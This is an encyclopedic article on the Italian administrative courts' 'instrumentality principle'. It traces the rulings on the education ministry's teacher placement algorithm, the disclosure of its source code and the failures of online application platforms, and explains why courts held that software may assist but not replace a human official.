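# The instrumentality principle in Italian administrative case law: software as an aid to the human official

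## Italian administrative procedure and the algorithm that placed teachers

The instrumentality principle is a rule of Italian administrative case law that software may only assist the human official in an administrative procedure, never replace them. The regional administrative court for Lazio set out the strictest version of the rule in 2018, in disputes over a program the education ministry used to assign teachers to schools.

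### The administrative courts

People in Italy who want to overturn a public authority's decision usually sue in the administrative courts, which are separate from the ordinary courts for civil and criminal cases. A regional administrative court (Tribunale amministrativo regionale, or TAR) hears the case first, and the Council of State (Consiglio di Stato) hears appeals.

*L'algoritmo, intelligente ma non troppo* (Nicotra and Varone, 2019) recounts the case of a group of teachers from Bari. They first sued before the TAR for Puglia, their own region. It declined the case in March 2016 because they were challenging part of a single national procedure, and an annulment would have had effects far outside Puglia. For the same reason, teachers from all over the country had their cases decided by the TAR for Lazio, the region of Rome, and the Bari group went there next. That court dismissed their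 claim in December 2016, and they appealed to the Council of State.

Claimants in these courts mostly ask for annulment. An unlawful administrative act has legal effect until someone removes it. A court that annuls the act removes that effect, as a rule back to the day the authority adopted it. The authority, not the court, then normally has to decide again, without the defect that the court found. A claimant who wins because the authority gave no reasons may therefore receive the same decision again with reasons attached.

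### A procedure under Law 241/1990

Law 241/1990, the general law on administrative procedure, governs how an authority gets from an application, such as a café owner's request to put tables on the pavement, to a decision. *Garanzie e limiti all'uso dei sistemi d'intelligenza artificiale nel procedimento amministrativo* (Tomassi, 2026) follows an older tradition in describing the procedure as the process by which a power becomes an act, and in which the authority must work out the public interest together with the people affected.

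The owner's application opens the procedure, though in other cases, such as an order to demolish an illegal building, the authority opens it on its own initiative. Article 2 requires the authority to close the procedure with an express decision within thirty days, unless a law or regulation sets another time limit. Under Article 5, the head of the office serves as the official in charge (*responsabile del procedimento*) or assigns that role to another employee. The people involved have a right to know this official's name.

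The authority must next tell the people whom the decision will directly affect that a procedure has begun, under Article 7. It must also tell other identifiable people whom the decision could harm, such as neighbours. Under Article 8, the notice must include, among other things, the subject, the official in charge, the deadline and where the file can be seen.

The official in charge then investigates. Under Article 6, this means checking that the application meets the legal conditions, establishing the facts, asking the applicant to correct mistaken or incomplete statements, and ordering technical checks and inspections, such as measuring the pavement. Meanwhile, Article 9 allows anyone whose interests the decision may harm to take part, and Article 10 lets participants read the file and submit written arguments and documents, which the authority must evaluate if they are relevant. The jurist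 Franco Ledda, whom Tomassi cites, pointed out that participants both add to the authority's information and contest its reading of that information.

At the end of the procedure, the official in charge takes the decision or passes the file to the body with the power to take it. That body may depart from the results of the investigation only if it explains why. Article 3 requires any decision to state the facts and legal grounds that led to it, in the light of the investigation. The TAR for Lazio explained in a May 2019 ruling (La Nuova Procedura Civile, 2019) that without reasons, first the person affected and then the judge cannot follow how the authority reached its result, which weakens the constitutional right to bring and defend a case.

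Article 3-bis is the only one of these provisions that concerns computers. At the time of the school disputes, it required authorities to encourage the use of electronic communication. Since 2020, it has required them to "act by means of computerised and telematic tools", as translated in *Automation and Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems in the Italian Public Administration* (Galetta and Pinotti 2023). Galetta considers the new text a sufficient basis for automating steps within a procedure, but not the final decision. None of the articles expressly forbids an automated decision, but they presuppose throughout that a named person is handling the file.

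### Two kinds of decision and two kinds of software

In a bound decision, the law fixes the content once the authority has established the facts. If a town must waive the nursery fee for every family with an income below €10,000, the official only has to check the income. The decision about the café tables is discretionary. The town weighs the owner's trade against pedestrians and noise, and could lawfully allow all the tables, half of them, or none after ten at night.

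Cavallo Perin and Alberti, in *Atti e procedimenti amministrativi digitali*, recall an old view that hardly any power is wholly bound, because someone must still interpret the facts of each case, such as whether a one-off gift from a grandparent counts as income. They therefore distinguish bound decisions, which include this human interpretation, from automated ones, which leave it out.

A deterministic algorithm applies rules that people have written, and the same input always produces the same output. Cavallo Perin and Alberti break its use into steps: entering the facts that the legal rule makes relevant, writing the rule as a chain of "if … then" conditions, and letting the program compute the output, which becomes the content of the decision. The nursery fee needs one such condition, "if income is below 10,000, then waive the fee."

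A machine learning system derives its rule from past cases instead of following one that someone has written out. Cavallo Perin and Alberti take their example from building law, where levelling a plot of land needs no permit but a lasting transformation of it does. Developers would give the system many past cases of both kinds, and it would derive a way to tell them apart. It would then propose a classification for each new plot, and an official would confirm or reject it. The system's logic is much harder to predict or explain than that of a deterministic program, so Cavallo Perin and Alberti limit their finding of compatibility with the principles of administrative action to deterministic programs.

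Galetta and Pinotti classify the school software as an expert system, an if/then program whose operation is fully determined in advance. The Lazio court thus developed the strict version of the instrumentality principle in response to a kind of program that lawyers can, at least in theory, read line by line.

### The hiring plan of 2015

The ministry (then known as MIUR) used automated placement in two separate procedures a year apart, a hiring plan and the transfers of 2016. The 2018 rulings concern the transfers, while the Council of State's best-known judgment, of April 2019, concerns the hiring plan. Commentators sometimes confuse the two procedures. Nicotra and Varone, for example, treat the 2018 rulings as rulings on the hiring algorithm.

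Law 107/2015, the "Buona Scuola" (good school) reform, authorised an extraordinary plan to give permanent jobs to teachers who had spent years on temporary contracts. Phase B of the plan filled posts still vacant after the ordinary round of recruitment. Phase C, a few weeks later, filled newly created posts, meant to widen what schools could offer and cover short absences. According to the hiring decree of MIUR (2015), state schools had 47,476 vacant posts for 2015/16, and the law added 48,812 ordinary posts and 6,446 posts for teachers who support pupils with disabilities.

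The program's inputs were each candidate's score and qualifications, the list of vacancies, and the candidate's preferences between support and ordinary posts and among the provinces. Candidates had to rank all 100 provinces, and MIUR (2015) warned in its questions and answers on the plan that they could not send the form otherwise. Voltattorni reported in *L'algoritmo-lotteria che sceglie i prof* (*Corriere della Sera*, September 2015) that teachers had named at most three provinces before the reform.

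Paragraphs 100 and 101 of the law's first article set the rule. The ministry was to take candidates in order of score, highest first, and go down each candidate's list of provinces in order, looking in each province for the type of post the candidate preferred. Candidates who were matched received an email offering them a post in a particular province. The software, supplied by an outside contractor, HP Enterprise Services Italia, ran for almost 60 hours. It filled about 9,000 of the 16,210 available posts and found no suitable candidates for the rest. To reassure Voltattorni, a ministry manager said, "It is all automated and there is no human intervention."

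Nearly 7,000 of those teachers faced a move far from home. One music teacher from Pesaro, on the Adriatic coast, was assigned to Trapani in western Sicily, 91st on her list. She planned to accept and then try to move closer to home. Blitz Quotidiano reported a final count of 8,532 acceptances out of 8,776 offers. This is weak evidence that the teachers were satisfied, since refusing meant turning down a permanent job.

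The Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza n. 2270* (2019) sets out the Bari teachers' more specific complaints. They were upper-secondary teachers on the ranking lists, and phase B had sent them to lower-secondary schools in distant provinces to teach subjects they had never taught. Phase C then gave colleagues ranked below them on the same lists posts in their own subjects and home provinces. The teachers said that no official had looked at their individual situations and that nobody had given them reasons.

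Some of this could happen without any fault in the code. Suppose two teachers both want Bari, one with 120 points and one with 80. In phase B there is no vacancy in Bari, so the first teacher gets a lower choice, Milan, and the second gets nothing. A few weeks later phase C opens new posts in Bari. The first teacher is already off the ranking list, so the second takes the job. The Bari group had no means of finding out whether the sequence of phases explained what happened to them or the program had also misapplied the law. In 2016 the TAR for Lazio acknowledged that how the algorithm worked had remained unknown, but it dismissed the claim, partly because the teachers had "been hired" in any event. Nicotra and Varone find this the least convincing passage in the judgment. Courts normally accept that a candidate has an interest in a better place, and the ministry itself had asked the teachers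 to rank the provinces.

### The transfers of 2016

The second procedure moved people who already had permanent jobs. Ministerial order 241 of 2016 implemented an extraordinary round of transfers announced in Law 107/2015, under detailed terms set by a national collective agreement. It was far larger than phase B. Cisl Scuola's *Mobilità insegnanti, ecco i veri numeri* (2017), a trade union's table from ministry data, counts 112,232 applications to move within a province and 95,098 to move between provinces. They led to 157,901 moves. About 85,000 of these gave a first permanent post to teachers the state had hired the year before, who had to apply to get one. Many of the teachers placed under the hiring plan therefore went through an algorithm twice.

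The ministry described the program as working in three steps, which were preparing the input data, assigning areas and schools, and publishing the results. The data included rankings, the teachers' personal details and their territorial preferences, which the office completed for those who had not listed enough. The program made the assignments by applying the priorities in the collective agreement, in four phases (A to D) for different categories of teacher. These phases are unrelated to phases B and C of the hiring plan. The program assigned some teachers to a school and others only to a "territorial area", a new grouping of schools within a province. Head teachers in each area then proposed posts to the teachers assigned there, under MIUR's *Indicazioni operative per l'individuazione dei docenti trasferiti o assegnati agli ambiti territoriali* (2016).

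Protests began that summer, above all in the South. According to teachers' committees' figures reported by Blitz Quotidiano, 1,700 teachers would have to leave Puglia, 700 Basilicata and 5,000 Sicily. The court cases concerned narrower complaints. The Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019) records that one group, hired permanently in phase C of the hiring plan, complained that the program had sent them further away than the provinces they had put first, although those provinces had free posts. Support teachers objected to the rules themselves, because a five-year obligation to stay in support work kept them from competing for ordinary posts.

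It is hard to say how much of the blame belongs to the software. Tuttoscuola's *Dalla A alla Z*, the education magazine's review of 2016, noted that the ministry admitted some errors but attributed the exodus to the small number of posts in the South and the many southern teachers who wanted them. This convincingly explains why teachers had to move so far, since even a perfect program would have sent thousands of people north. It does not answer a teacher who says that a post in her chosen province was free and went to somebody with fewer points. To settle that, one would have to see how the program had treated her application.

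### Computers as aids, or as a new way of deciding

Italian lawyers had been arguing about the place of computers in public decisions since the 1970s. Cavallo Perin and Alberti distinguish two lines of thought that go back to the first government computing projects. In the first, the computer is an aid, and the law is an external check on technology built by others. In the second, technology changes the form and substance of the administration and how it makes decisions, and administrative lawyers should help design that change.

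For a while, the second line could rely on Article 3 of Legislative Decree 39/1993, which was still in force when the ministry ran the hiring plan in 2015. It provided that authorities would, as a rule, prepare their administrative acts through automated information systems. Cavallo Perin and Alberti read "prepare" broadly, so that the provision entrusted automated systems with gathering knowledge and making the decision itself, as well as printing the result.

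Parliament and government never built on the 1993 rule. The main statute on digital government, the Digital Administration Code of 2005, does not define an automated decision, and its 2016 reform repealed the rule. Galetta and D'Ancona, in *Italy*, adopt Enrico Carloni's assessment that the code takes a "traditional" view, in which technology serves decision-making processes that remain the responsibility of human officials. Cavallo Perin and Alberti hold that the older idea survives in the 2020 version of Article 3-bis. The wording favours Galetta and D'Ancona. An authority that must "act by means of" electronic tools could comply just by sending email, whereas the 1993 rule concerned how an act is produced.

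### The right to see the source code

The first important ruling on the school software concerned access to the algorithm, not whether the ministry had been entitled to use it. The teachers' union Gilda and its national coordinator had asked to see the algorithm behind the 2016 transfers between provinces. In September 2016 the ministry gave them a memorandum from the developer, HPE Services, which summarised the rules and described the program in ordinary Italian. The union's lawyer immediately objected that the description left out some of the conditions in the collective agreement, and asked for the source code, the program as its programmers had written it. The ministry refused, arguing that source code was not an "administrative document" and that intellectual property law protected it.

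TAR Lazio (2017), in judgment no. 3769 of 22 March, rejected both arguments. It held that it could rule only on access to the documents, because disputes about the transfers belonged to the ordinary courts. Article 22 of Law 241/1990 gives people with a direct, concrete and current interest a right to see administrative documents. These include internal acts and acts governed by private law, as long as an authority holds them and they concern an activity of public interest. The judges found that the algorithm alone had identified each teacher's post, and that the collection of data, the investigation and the final act had all merged into the running of the program. The software therefore counted as an electronic administrative act, and the people affected were entitled to obtain it.

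The court rejected several objections to disclosing the source code. To the objection that only a programmer can read it, the court replied that a citizen can hire one and that the ministry had chosen to use software. A private firm had written the program, but it had been commissioned to do so for a public task. The objection that matters most for the later case law was that software merely helps the official carry out a decision the authority has already taken. The judges replied that the authority had only outlined the decision in advance, and that the program gave it concrete content and went through the steps a human official would otherwise have taken. The court treated this as a reason to disclose the code in 2017, and a year later the same section treated it as a reason to hold the procedure unlawful.

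TAR Lazio accepted that the program was probably protected by copyright but found that this did not matter, because copyright protects the author's economic interests, and reading and copying the code to defend teachers' rights does not exploit it commercially. The union could use what it learned only to defend those rights. The court also found the memorandum insufficient, because it came from one of the parties to the dispute and nobody could check for programming errors without the code.

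The court also said that an electronically produced act is lawful for bound decisions, because the program turns facts and legal rules into a formal chain of reasoning with a fixed result. Most scholars thought discretionary decisions were incompatible with such a process. The judges asked whether the real limit might be scientific rather than legal, depending on whether anyone can reconstruct the reasoning as a series of program steps. They left the question open because they considered placing teachers a bound activity, complicated only by the number of objective elements to combine. Tomassi lists the judgment among the early ones that denied algorithms a place in administrative procedure, but the text does not support that reading, at least for bound decisions.

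The court annulled the refusal and gave the ministry thirty days to hand over the code. In June 2019 the same section recognised the same right of access to the software used for the written tests in a competition for head teachers. The ruling appears in La Nuova Procedura Civile's *Sì al diritto di accesso all'algoritmo di calcolo del software* (2019).

Gilda gave the transfer code to four engineers, whose report Molise Tabloid summarised. They found one phase written in COBOL, a language from around 1960, and the other three in C. They called the program bloated and redundant for a logically simple job, and thought that several programmers had reworked it over the years to different standards. The union had commissioned the report, so its harsh description of the program deserves some caution. The list of missing material is easier to credit: some lines of the code, files to which the code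 referred, the technical specifications, and the structure of the database that held the inputs and outputs. Without these, the engineers could not fully check how the program had moved teachers around the country. They also could not tell whether the contractor or the ministry had entered the data.

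## The earlier rule for online applications: software must serve the procedure

Italian courts heard disputes over online applications before they faced software that made decisions. Authorities had begun to accept applications for public jobs, qualifications and contracts only through a website, and people whose applications did not get through went to court. The idea that software must serve the administrative procedure developed in these cases from about 2013.

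The 2016 teacher competition offered 63,712 posts and drew 165,578 applications, all of them online, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Concorso scuola 165mila domande ma è rischio caos ricorsi*. The union Anief had asked for more time because of a system crash that it said had caused trouble for thousands of teachers, but the ministry still closed applications at 2 p.m. on 30 March.

In a typical dispute, the authority accepts applications only through a website and sets a deadline to the minute. The applicant fills in the form and uploads the documents but cannot submit the application before the deadline, because the server stalls or a compulsory field will not accept an entry. The authority finds nothing from this person on its list of applications received and treats them as never having applied, so they are out of the competition without any official having decided to exclude them. If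 they complain, the authority may produce a statement from the firm that runs the platform, certifying that everything worked.

Provenzano (2018), in *Procedure competitive telematiche e malfunzionamento del sistema*, identifies two risks that paper applications do not have. "Network risk" comes from overloaded or slow connections, and "technological risk" comes from the systems themselves, which can fail even when they are advanced. The Digital Administration Code has no general rule on either risk, so the courts had to decide who should bear them.

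### The authority chose the system

In judgment no. 481 of 25 January 2013, the Council of State ruled on an online tender (a competition for a public contract). It held that the authority bore the risk of a failed transmission because it alone had chosen the transmission system and had required all bidders to use it. For the same reason, the authority bore the loss if nobody could establish whether the sender had made a mistake or the system had damaged the transmission. Chirumbolo (2020), in *Gare d'appalto telematiche*, traces both rules to this judgment.

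According to Cavallo Perin and Alberti, the rule rests on the authority's control over the system and all dealings with the firm that runs it. The authority also gains a good deal from handling documents digitally, and in return it must be able to correct the occasional fault. The rule about doubtful cases also has a practical justification, because the server logs that could settle the question belong to the authority or its contractor, while the applicant usually has only a few screenshots. In an order of February 2018 that Provenzano cites, screenshots and a reply from the ministry's help desk were enough to persuade the TAR for Lazio.

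In judgment no. 1094 of 28 July 2015, the TAR for Puglia, sitting in Bari, followed the Council of State and held that an authority must take the initiative to cure "mere anomalies" in sending. Chirumbolo also attributes to this judgment the more general statement that computer procedures are instrumental to the administrative procedure they are part of. Technical problems therefore must not obstruct dealings between citizens and authorities or between authorities.

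A later case from the same court shows how much the rule about doubt can affect a dispute. The company that runs Puglia's airports set a deadline of noon on 16 May 2019 for bids on a data protection and cybersecurity contract. One group of firms uploaded its documents in time, but the platform repeatedly required information that the firms were unable to enter. They called the help desk several times. After thirteen attempts the bid went through, ten minutes late and in four copies. The firms reported the fault by certified email that day. Some days later the airport company replied with the platform operator's statement that the system had worked, and refused to admit them.

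In court the airport company blamed the bidders' web browser. The judges replied in April 2020 that a fault on the operator's side could equally explain the blockage, and that neither the company nor the operator had proved otherwise. The repeated failures, followed by four successful copies, also raised doubts about the platform. The court annulled the exclusion without requiring the bidders to show what had gone wrong.

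In that case the authority had a late bid and only had to count it. When nothing has arrived, the applicant needs a new chance to apply. Cavallo Perin and Alberti cite two judgments of the TAR for Lombardy in Milan, no. 2109 of September 2018 and no. 40 of January 2019, in which a malfunction that was not the applicant's fault had stopped an application from arriving. Both cases led to the deadline being reopened, even though it was peremptory, meaning that an authority can normally accept nothing after it.

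### Helping applicants correct defects

The 2013 judgment specifically mentioned *soccorso istruttorio* (roughly "assistance during the investigation") as a way to repair faults. Under this procedure, based on Article 6 of Law 241/1990, the official in charge can ask applicants to correct or complete what they have submitted, so that those who meet the requirements don't lose out because of a paperwork error.

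Carullo (2016), in *Segnalazione sentenza TAR Lombardia*, describes an ordinary case in which a candidate in a public competition gave incomplete details of her master's degree. She already held the degree when she applied, and had given its date, university, subject and length. The Milan court restated the rule that the duty to assist arises only if the official in charge can notice the error or gap. In this case, the examining commission had noticed the gap.

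That condition is awkward for online applications. An official who receives a paper form with an empty box can telephone the applicant, but if a website refuses to send the incomplete form, the official never sees it. To help such applicants, courts had to extend the duty from correcting a document the authority holds to accepting one it never received.

TAR Lazio (2018), judgment no. 8717 of 2 August 2018, concerned an academic who tried to apply for the national scientific qualification, which people need before a university can appoint them as professors. The application was complete, including attachments, but the applicant could not transmit it through the site run by Cineca, a computing consortium. The rules excluded anyone who did not apply online, and the ministry refused to let the applicant fix the problem afterwards.

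The court held that the refusal was unlawful. It did not regard the application as late, because the applicant had entered everything correctly and only the sending had failed. The court reasoned that someone who applies on paper can be expected to allow for an airline strike or a road accident, but the time needed online depends on how the authority has configured its system, which even a competent user cannot predict. An authority may therefore accept applications only online, but it must then provide *soccorso istruttorio*, at least where the deadline is rigid and the form complex. It made no difference that the applicant had started close to the deadline.

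### Software in a "serving" position

To support this result, the judges quoted an earlier ruling of their own section, no. 8312 of 2016, which held that computer procedures must occupy a "necessarily *servente*" ("serving" or "ancillary") position in relation to administrative procedures. The rest of the quoted sentence, about technical problems and orderly dealings with the administration, is so close to the statement Chirumbolo traces to Bari in 2015 that the Rome judges probably took it from there. The 2016 ruling uses "serving" where the Bari statement uses "instrumental", but the rule is the same.

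The August 2018 judgment also quoted two Bari rulings of 2016 that explained the problem more fully. In no. 806, of 27 June, the court called it manifestly unreasonable and unjust for a system to exclude people through mere malfunctions and so "exercise impersonally" real administrative activity. In no. 896 it added that such an exclusion happens with no procedure, no reasons and no assessment of the case by an official. It told authorities to keep a traditional procedure in reserve for future mass competitions in case the computers failed.

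The Bari judges' complaints go beyond the question of risk, which depends on whose fault the breakdown was. They also objected that a malfunction had produced the effect of a decision without anyone deciding, and this objection would apply even if the person excluded had no right to take part. Still, they wanted only a modest remedy, in which an official would deal with the application and a paper form would be available in case the site went down.

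### Applicants who start too late

Some courts were stricter. In judgment no. 565 of 18 January 2013, one week before the Council of State's ruling, another section of the TAR for Lazio held that a malfunction does not reopen the deadline for everyone who missed it, but only entitles applicants to send the application some other way before the deadline. Provenzano calls this line of cases "rigorist" and considers it very much a minority view. It relies on the civil code's standard of professional diligence, under which it expects applicants to foresee a breakdown and have a backup plan. In 2017 the same Lazio section applied this even where the competition rules forbade any other way of applying. The Bari court's first section, which had decided no. 1094 in 2015, also took the strict view in two judgments of May 2017.

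Provenzano objects that the strict line of cases lets an authority benefit from its own failure. Article 10-bis of Law 241/1990 forbids an authority to refuse an application because of shortcomings or delays for which the authority is responsible. The objection seems right, especially where the court blames the applicant for not using an alternative that the authority had banned.

Provenzano also objects to the majority line, because an applicant readmitted after the deadline has had more time to prepare than rivals who applied on time. A 2017 amendment to the 2016 procurement code addressed this problem for tenders. When the platform fails, the authority must suspend the deadline and extend it in proportion to the seriousness of the failure. Bidders who have already submitted may withdraw and replace their bids, so everyone benefits from the extra time. But an authority cannot extend a deadline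 that has already expired, and in most of the disputes Provenzano surveyed, the fault came to light only after the deadline. He also worries that an authority could invent a breakdown to help a company it favours that was not ready. He thinks it is too early to ban paper and would prefer to make online applications optional, so that those who choose them accept the risk.

Judgment no. 7352 of the Consiglio di Stato (2020) is the most detailed ruling against an applicant. The Brindisi health authority had set a deadline of 2 p.m. on 24 July 2019 for bids to provide armed guards. The security firm IVRI finished submitting its bid 25 seconds late. It blamed a slow platform, and the first court agreed, citing repeated warnings that a session was already in use. On appeal, the judges asked AGID, the state's digital agency, to examine the server log.

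AGID found no sign of a blockage or slowdown. The user had first connected at 9.22 and had then been inactive for a total of about ninety minutes. One 22-minute pause began only 43 minutes before the deadline. At 13.50 the platform confirmed that the documents were complete, but the user still had to generate, sign and upload the two bid envelopes.

The Council of State kept the rule that an authority bears the loss when the cause of a failure remains uncertain. It found no such uncertainty here, because the health authority had produced the log and it showed no faults. IVRI replied that the log covered only the platform, and that the delay might have come from the network the platform used. The court answered that connection speeds are commonly known to vary and that a bidder must leave time for this. The decision narrows the 2013 rule to doubts about the platform. If the delay may have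 come from the wider network, the bidder now bears the loss.

The delay of only 25 seconds did not help IVRI either, because the judges took it only as proof that an earlier start would have been enough. *Soccorso istruttorio* could not excuse lateness, since tenders need fixed rules to keep the competition equal.

This is hard to reconcile with the TAR for Lazio's ruling two years earlier. Both courts accepted that the time needed to apply online varies, but the TAR concluded that a late start should not count against the applicant, while the Council of State concluded that applicants should start early. The settings explain part of the difference. IVRI was a company competing for one contract, and admitting it would have disadvantaged a rival, whereas the academic wanted a qualification with no fixed number of places. The evidence also differed, since the TAR treated the difficulties in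 sending the application as established.

An authority can also try to shift the risk to bidders through the terms of the tender. Chirumbolo reports another Council of State judgment, no. 8760, in which a health authority's rules made bidders bear all the risk of using the system, including malfunctions. The bidder lost, having failed to challenge that clause in time.

### From failed applications to automated decisions

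All these cases concerned submitting an application to a person who would judge it. The applicants who won were admitted late or given a new deadline, and the competition then continued on the same platform. In the airport case, the bidders also challenged the obligation to bid online, as a fallback argument. The court annulled their exclusion and left the obligation in place. Nothing in the rulings prevented an authority from automating a decision, provided that a technical fault did not deprive anyone of the chance to apply.

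Courts could nevertheless use the same vocabulary for another purpose. About five weeks after the ruling on the academic's application, the same section of the TAR for Lazio objected that the ministry had left the transfer of teachers to an "impersonal algorithm". *No all'utilizzo di algoritmi nei procedimenti amministrativi* (La Nuova Procedura Civile, 2019) reprints the passage, which cites none of the platform cases. The court also demanded much more than the earlier rule had. Under that rule, applicants had no grounds for complaint if the platform worked properly, but the Lazio court came to hold that even precise software can never fully replace an official's investigation. *Il giudice amministrativo e gli algoritmi* (Ferrara, 2019) quotes the court's words.

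## The Lazio court's rulings of 2018 and 2019: software may assist but not replace the official

On 10 September 2018, section III-bis of the TAR for Lazio decided seven cases about the 2016 teacher transfers in judgments nos. 9224 to 9230, which Nicotra and Varone call twins. Later courts and commentators usually quote no. 9224 for the argument that running an algorithm is not administrative activity, and no. 9230 for the rule that software may have only an auxiliary role.

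### The teachers' case

The claimants in no. 9230 were the phase C teachers who said they had missed free posts in their preferred provinces. According to Nicotra and Varone, the teachers argued that the ministry had handed the transfers to an "unknown" algorithm with no connection to any administrative activity. They said this broke a basic rule, the *strumentalità* (instrumentality) of computers in administrative procedures, from which the principle takes its name.

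The court ruled for the teachers on two separate grounds, which the Consiglio di Stato summarised when it decided the ministry's appeal in December 2019. The court first found that the transfer rules breached equality because they made no exception to support teachers' five-year obligation, although Law 107/2015 had lifted a three-year obligation to stay in one place so that other teachers could take part. Support teachers could have won on this ground without objecting to the algorithm. The court also found that the ministry had left the transfers to the algorithm and had carried out no administrative activity of its own.

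When the same section ordered the ministry to disclose the source code a year and a half earlier, it said that disputes about the transfers themselves belonged to the ordinary courts. The section may have agreed to decide this time because the 2018 claimants challenged the national procedure that the ministerial order had set up.

### From an "impersonal algorithm" to the official as master

The court called it decisive that "a real administrative activity" was missing, because the ministry had entrusted the whole assignment of teachers to "an impersonal algorithm". In a passage from no. 9224 reprinted by La Nuova Procedura Civile, the judges equate activity with the product of human actions, so whatever a program does by applying mathematical rules is not activity in the legal sense. On this view, the ministry had run no procedure at all, rather than one with a defect such as a missing notice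 or a late decision.

The judges then rejected the practical defence that the ministry had to place a huge number of teachers across the whole country. They held that no degree of complexity, and no number of people or areas involved, can justify handing a procedure to a mechanism "orphaned" of any capacity to evaluate individual cases, a capacity that belongs to the traditional investigation. The court considered this capacity especially necessary where a procedure ends in decisions that affect people's legal positions, as a transfer to another region does.

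The court acknowledged that the ministry's program took account of each teacher's score, qualifications and personal position, but said that such a program can "never" secure the safeguards in Articles 2, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 of Law 241/1990. These articles range from the procedural deadline to the right to submit arguments. The judges saw them as rules about the relationship between citizens and public power, rules that the legislature had taken from long-established case law and scholarship.

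Suppose a teacher claims priority because she cares for a disabled parent, but attaches an expired certificate. An official who notices the date can ask her for a new one under Article 6. A program with a condition such as "if certificate valid, then apply priority" denies her priority and moves on to the next teacher. The program has applied the rule correctly to the data it received, but in the court's view such a procedure lacks someone to ask whether the data are right. Maglione (2020), in *La Pubblica Amministrazione “al varco” dell’Industria 4.0*, points out that the judges in no. 9230 gave particular weight to this personal dialogue between official and applicant, calling it an "ineludible" principle contained in Article 6 and connected with the existence of an official in charge.

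The court also objected that the ministry had given no reasons for the placements, and it repeated this objection in May 2019. According to Maglione, no. 9230 cites Article 3 of Law 241/1990, on the duty to give reasons, and Article 10-bis, which requires an authority to tell applicants why it intends to refuse their application and let them reply before it does so.

In paragraph 5.1 of no. 9230, the judges wrote that computer procedures can never replace an official's work of finding out, gathering and judging, even if they reach their highest degree of precision "and indeed perfection". Only an investigation by an official who is a natural person can do that work. The court's objection would therefore apply even to a program that worked correctly, though it had material for finding this one faulty. According to Molise Tabloid, the engineers' report for the Gilda union had also found that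 the program handled its input data wrongly.

Nicotra and Varone quote a further passage about the official's work. An official collects accounts of the facts and of people's personal situations, sometimes weighs and compares interests, and consequently has to give reasons. The court considered only human "dianoetic" activity capable of this, using a term from Greek philosophy for step-by-step reasoning. The word is a surprising choice in a dispute about school placements, since a deterministic algorithm certainly does work through a chain of conditions step by step. The judges evidently meant the understanding of a situation that comes before any such chain.

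The court therefore held that the official must remain the *dominus* (master or owner) of the procedure and must also dominate the computer procedures, which the authority sets up "in a serving function". Software may have only "an instrumental and merely auxiliary role" and may never dominate human activity or act as a substitute for it. The word "serving" comes from the platform cases. Maglione cites several rulings that use that formula, including the Council of State's no. 5136 of November 2017. In September 2018 the TAR applied the word to a program that had run to the end and placed everybody, rather than one that had crashed.

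The court called the alternative a "deleterious Orwellian prospect" in which the administration gives up control of the investigation and stops making the decision. The judges held that four higher-ranking provisions rule this out. Article 3 of the Constitution guarantees equality, and Article 24 the right to bring and defend a case. Article 97 requires public offices to work well and impartially, and the court traced the participation rules of Law 241/1990 to it. The fourth provision, Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, guarantees the right to a fair hearing.

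The Lazio judges based their rule entirely on Italian procedural law and general constitutional guarantees. Their May 2019 judgment, no. 6606, did not mention Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Filodiritto's *Law and Policy of the Media in a Comparative Perspective* finds this omission significant. The court may have left Article 22 out because the ministry ran the transfers in 2016, before the regulation began to apply in May 2018. However, the Council of State did rely on Article 22 when it reviewed the same transfers in December 2019.

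### The rule as a test

Put together, the judgments amount to a test with three conditions. An authority may use software in a procedure if:

- an official who is a natural person conducts the investigation, which means gathering the facts, dealing with the people affected and assessing what they submit;
- that official controls the software, and the software only helps;
- a person takes the decision and gives the reasons for it.

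If the authority instead leaves the investigation and the decision to the program, the procedure is unlawful and the court annulls the resulting decisions.

A claimant can win without showing that the program made a mistake. Suppose the program sends a teacher with 80 points to Milan, and an official applying the same rules by hand would have done the same. Under the strict version she still wins, because nobody investigated her case. She also does not have to prove that the ministry skipped a particular step. On appeal, the ministry argued that it had no duty to notify the teachers that a procedure had begun. The Council of State replied that this was irrelevant, because the TAR had not relied on a missing notice.

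The rule also applies where the law leaves the authority no choice. In 2017 the same section of the court had described the placement of teachers as a bound activity and had considered automation lawful for bound decisions. In 2018 it annulled the results of the same program. Maglione attributes part of the change to what the claimants asked for. The union in the 2017 case wanted the source code, and the judges asked whether people could still learn the reasons for a decision once a program had produced it. The 2018 claimants wanted an annulment, and in Maglione's reading the judges held on principle that the procedure was unlawful because the ministry had automated it, regardless of how.

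A ministry that published the code and explained every placement might overcome the objection about reasons, since each teacher could follow how the program had reached its result. The rest of the argument would still apply, because no official would have checked the facts and listened to the teacher beforehand. The clause about perfection also makes it unlikely that good documentation alone would be enough.

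The court's references to the Constitution have a consequence that it did not spell out. If the Constitution itself requires a human investigation, Parliament cannot remove the requirement by ordinary law. The jurist Civitarese Matteucci, whom Maglione cites, concludes that on the TAR's reasoning even a statute that authorised automated decisions and regulated them in detail would be unconstitutional. The TAR could not set such a statute aside itself and would have to refer it to the Constitutional Court.

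### What software may still do

The strict version still allows officials to use software. Tomassi reads the early rulings as allowing even the most advanced computer procedures in an investigation, as long as the official can still consciously govern and manage them and the decision remains attributable to that official. An official may therefore store the applications in a database, have a program add up each teacher's points, and sort the candidates by score.

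Maglione draws the line in a similar place. Officials have long used automatic tools for a single check or one part of an investigation, and he compares these tools to the knowledge and skills that anyone brings to a job. He distinguishes them from a machine that both investigates and decides, with no human thinking in between. He also cites the jurist Vaccari, who distinguishes three kinds of computerised decision: one that an official types on a computer and prints, one that an official writes and signs digitally, and one whose content a processor produces without any human contribution. Only the third kind conflicts with the 2018 judgments.

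The judgments give much less guidance on most real systems, which lie somewhere between a calculator and a program that decides everything. Under the central sentence of no. 9230, software may not replace the official's work "truly fully". A close reading of this would permit software to replace part of it. Yet the same sentence also rules out any role as a surrogate for human activity, and a program that decides whether a certificate is valid is a surrogate for the person who used to check certificates.

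Galetta and the Argentine jurist Corvalán, whom Maglione cites, distinguish three levels of automation. At one end, a system works without human intervention, which the strict version of the principle forbids. At the other, a system learns from data and offers predictions to assist a person, which looks auxiliary. In the middle, a system needs a person only to let the procedure pass from one phase to the next. Whether that person is a *dominus* depends on what they do before letting it pass, and the court never described the minimum they must do.

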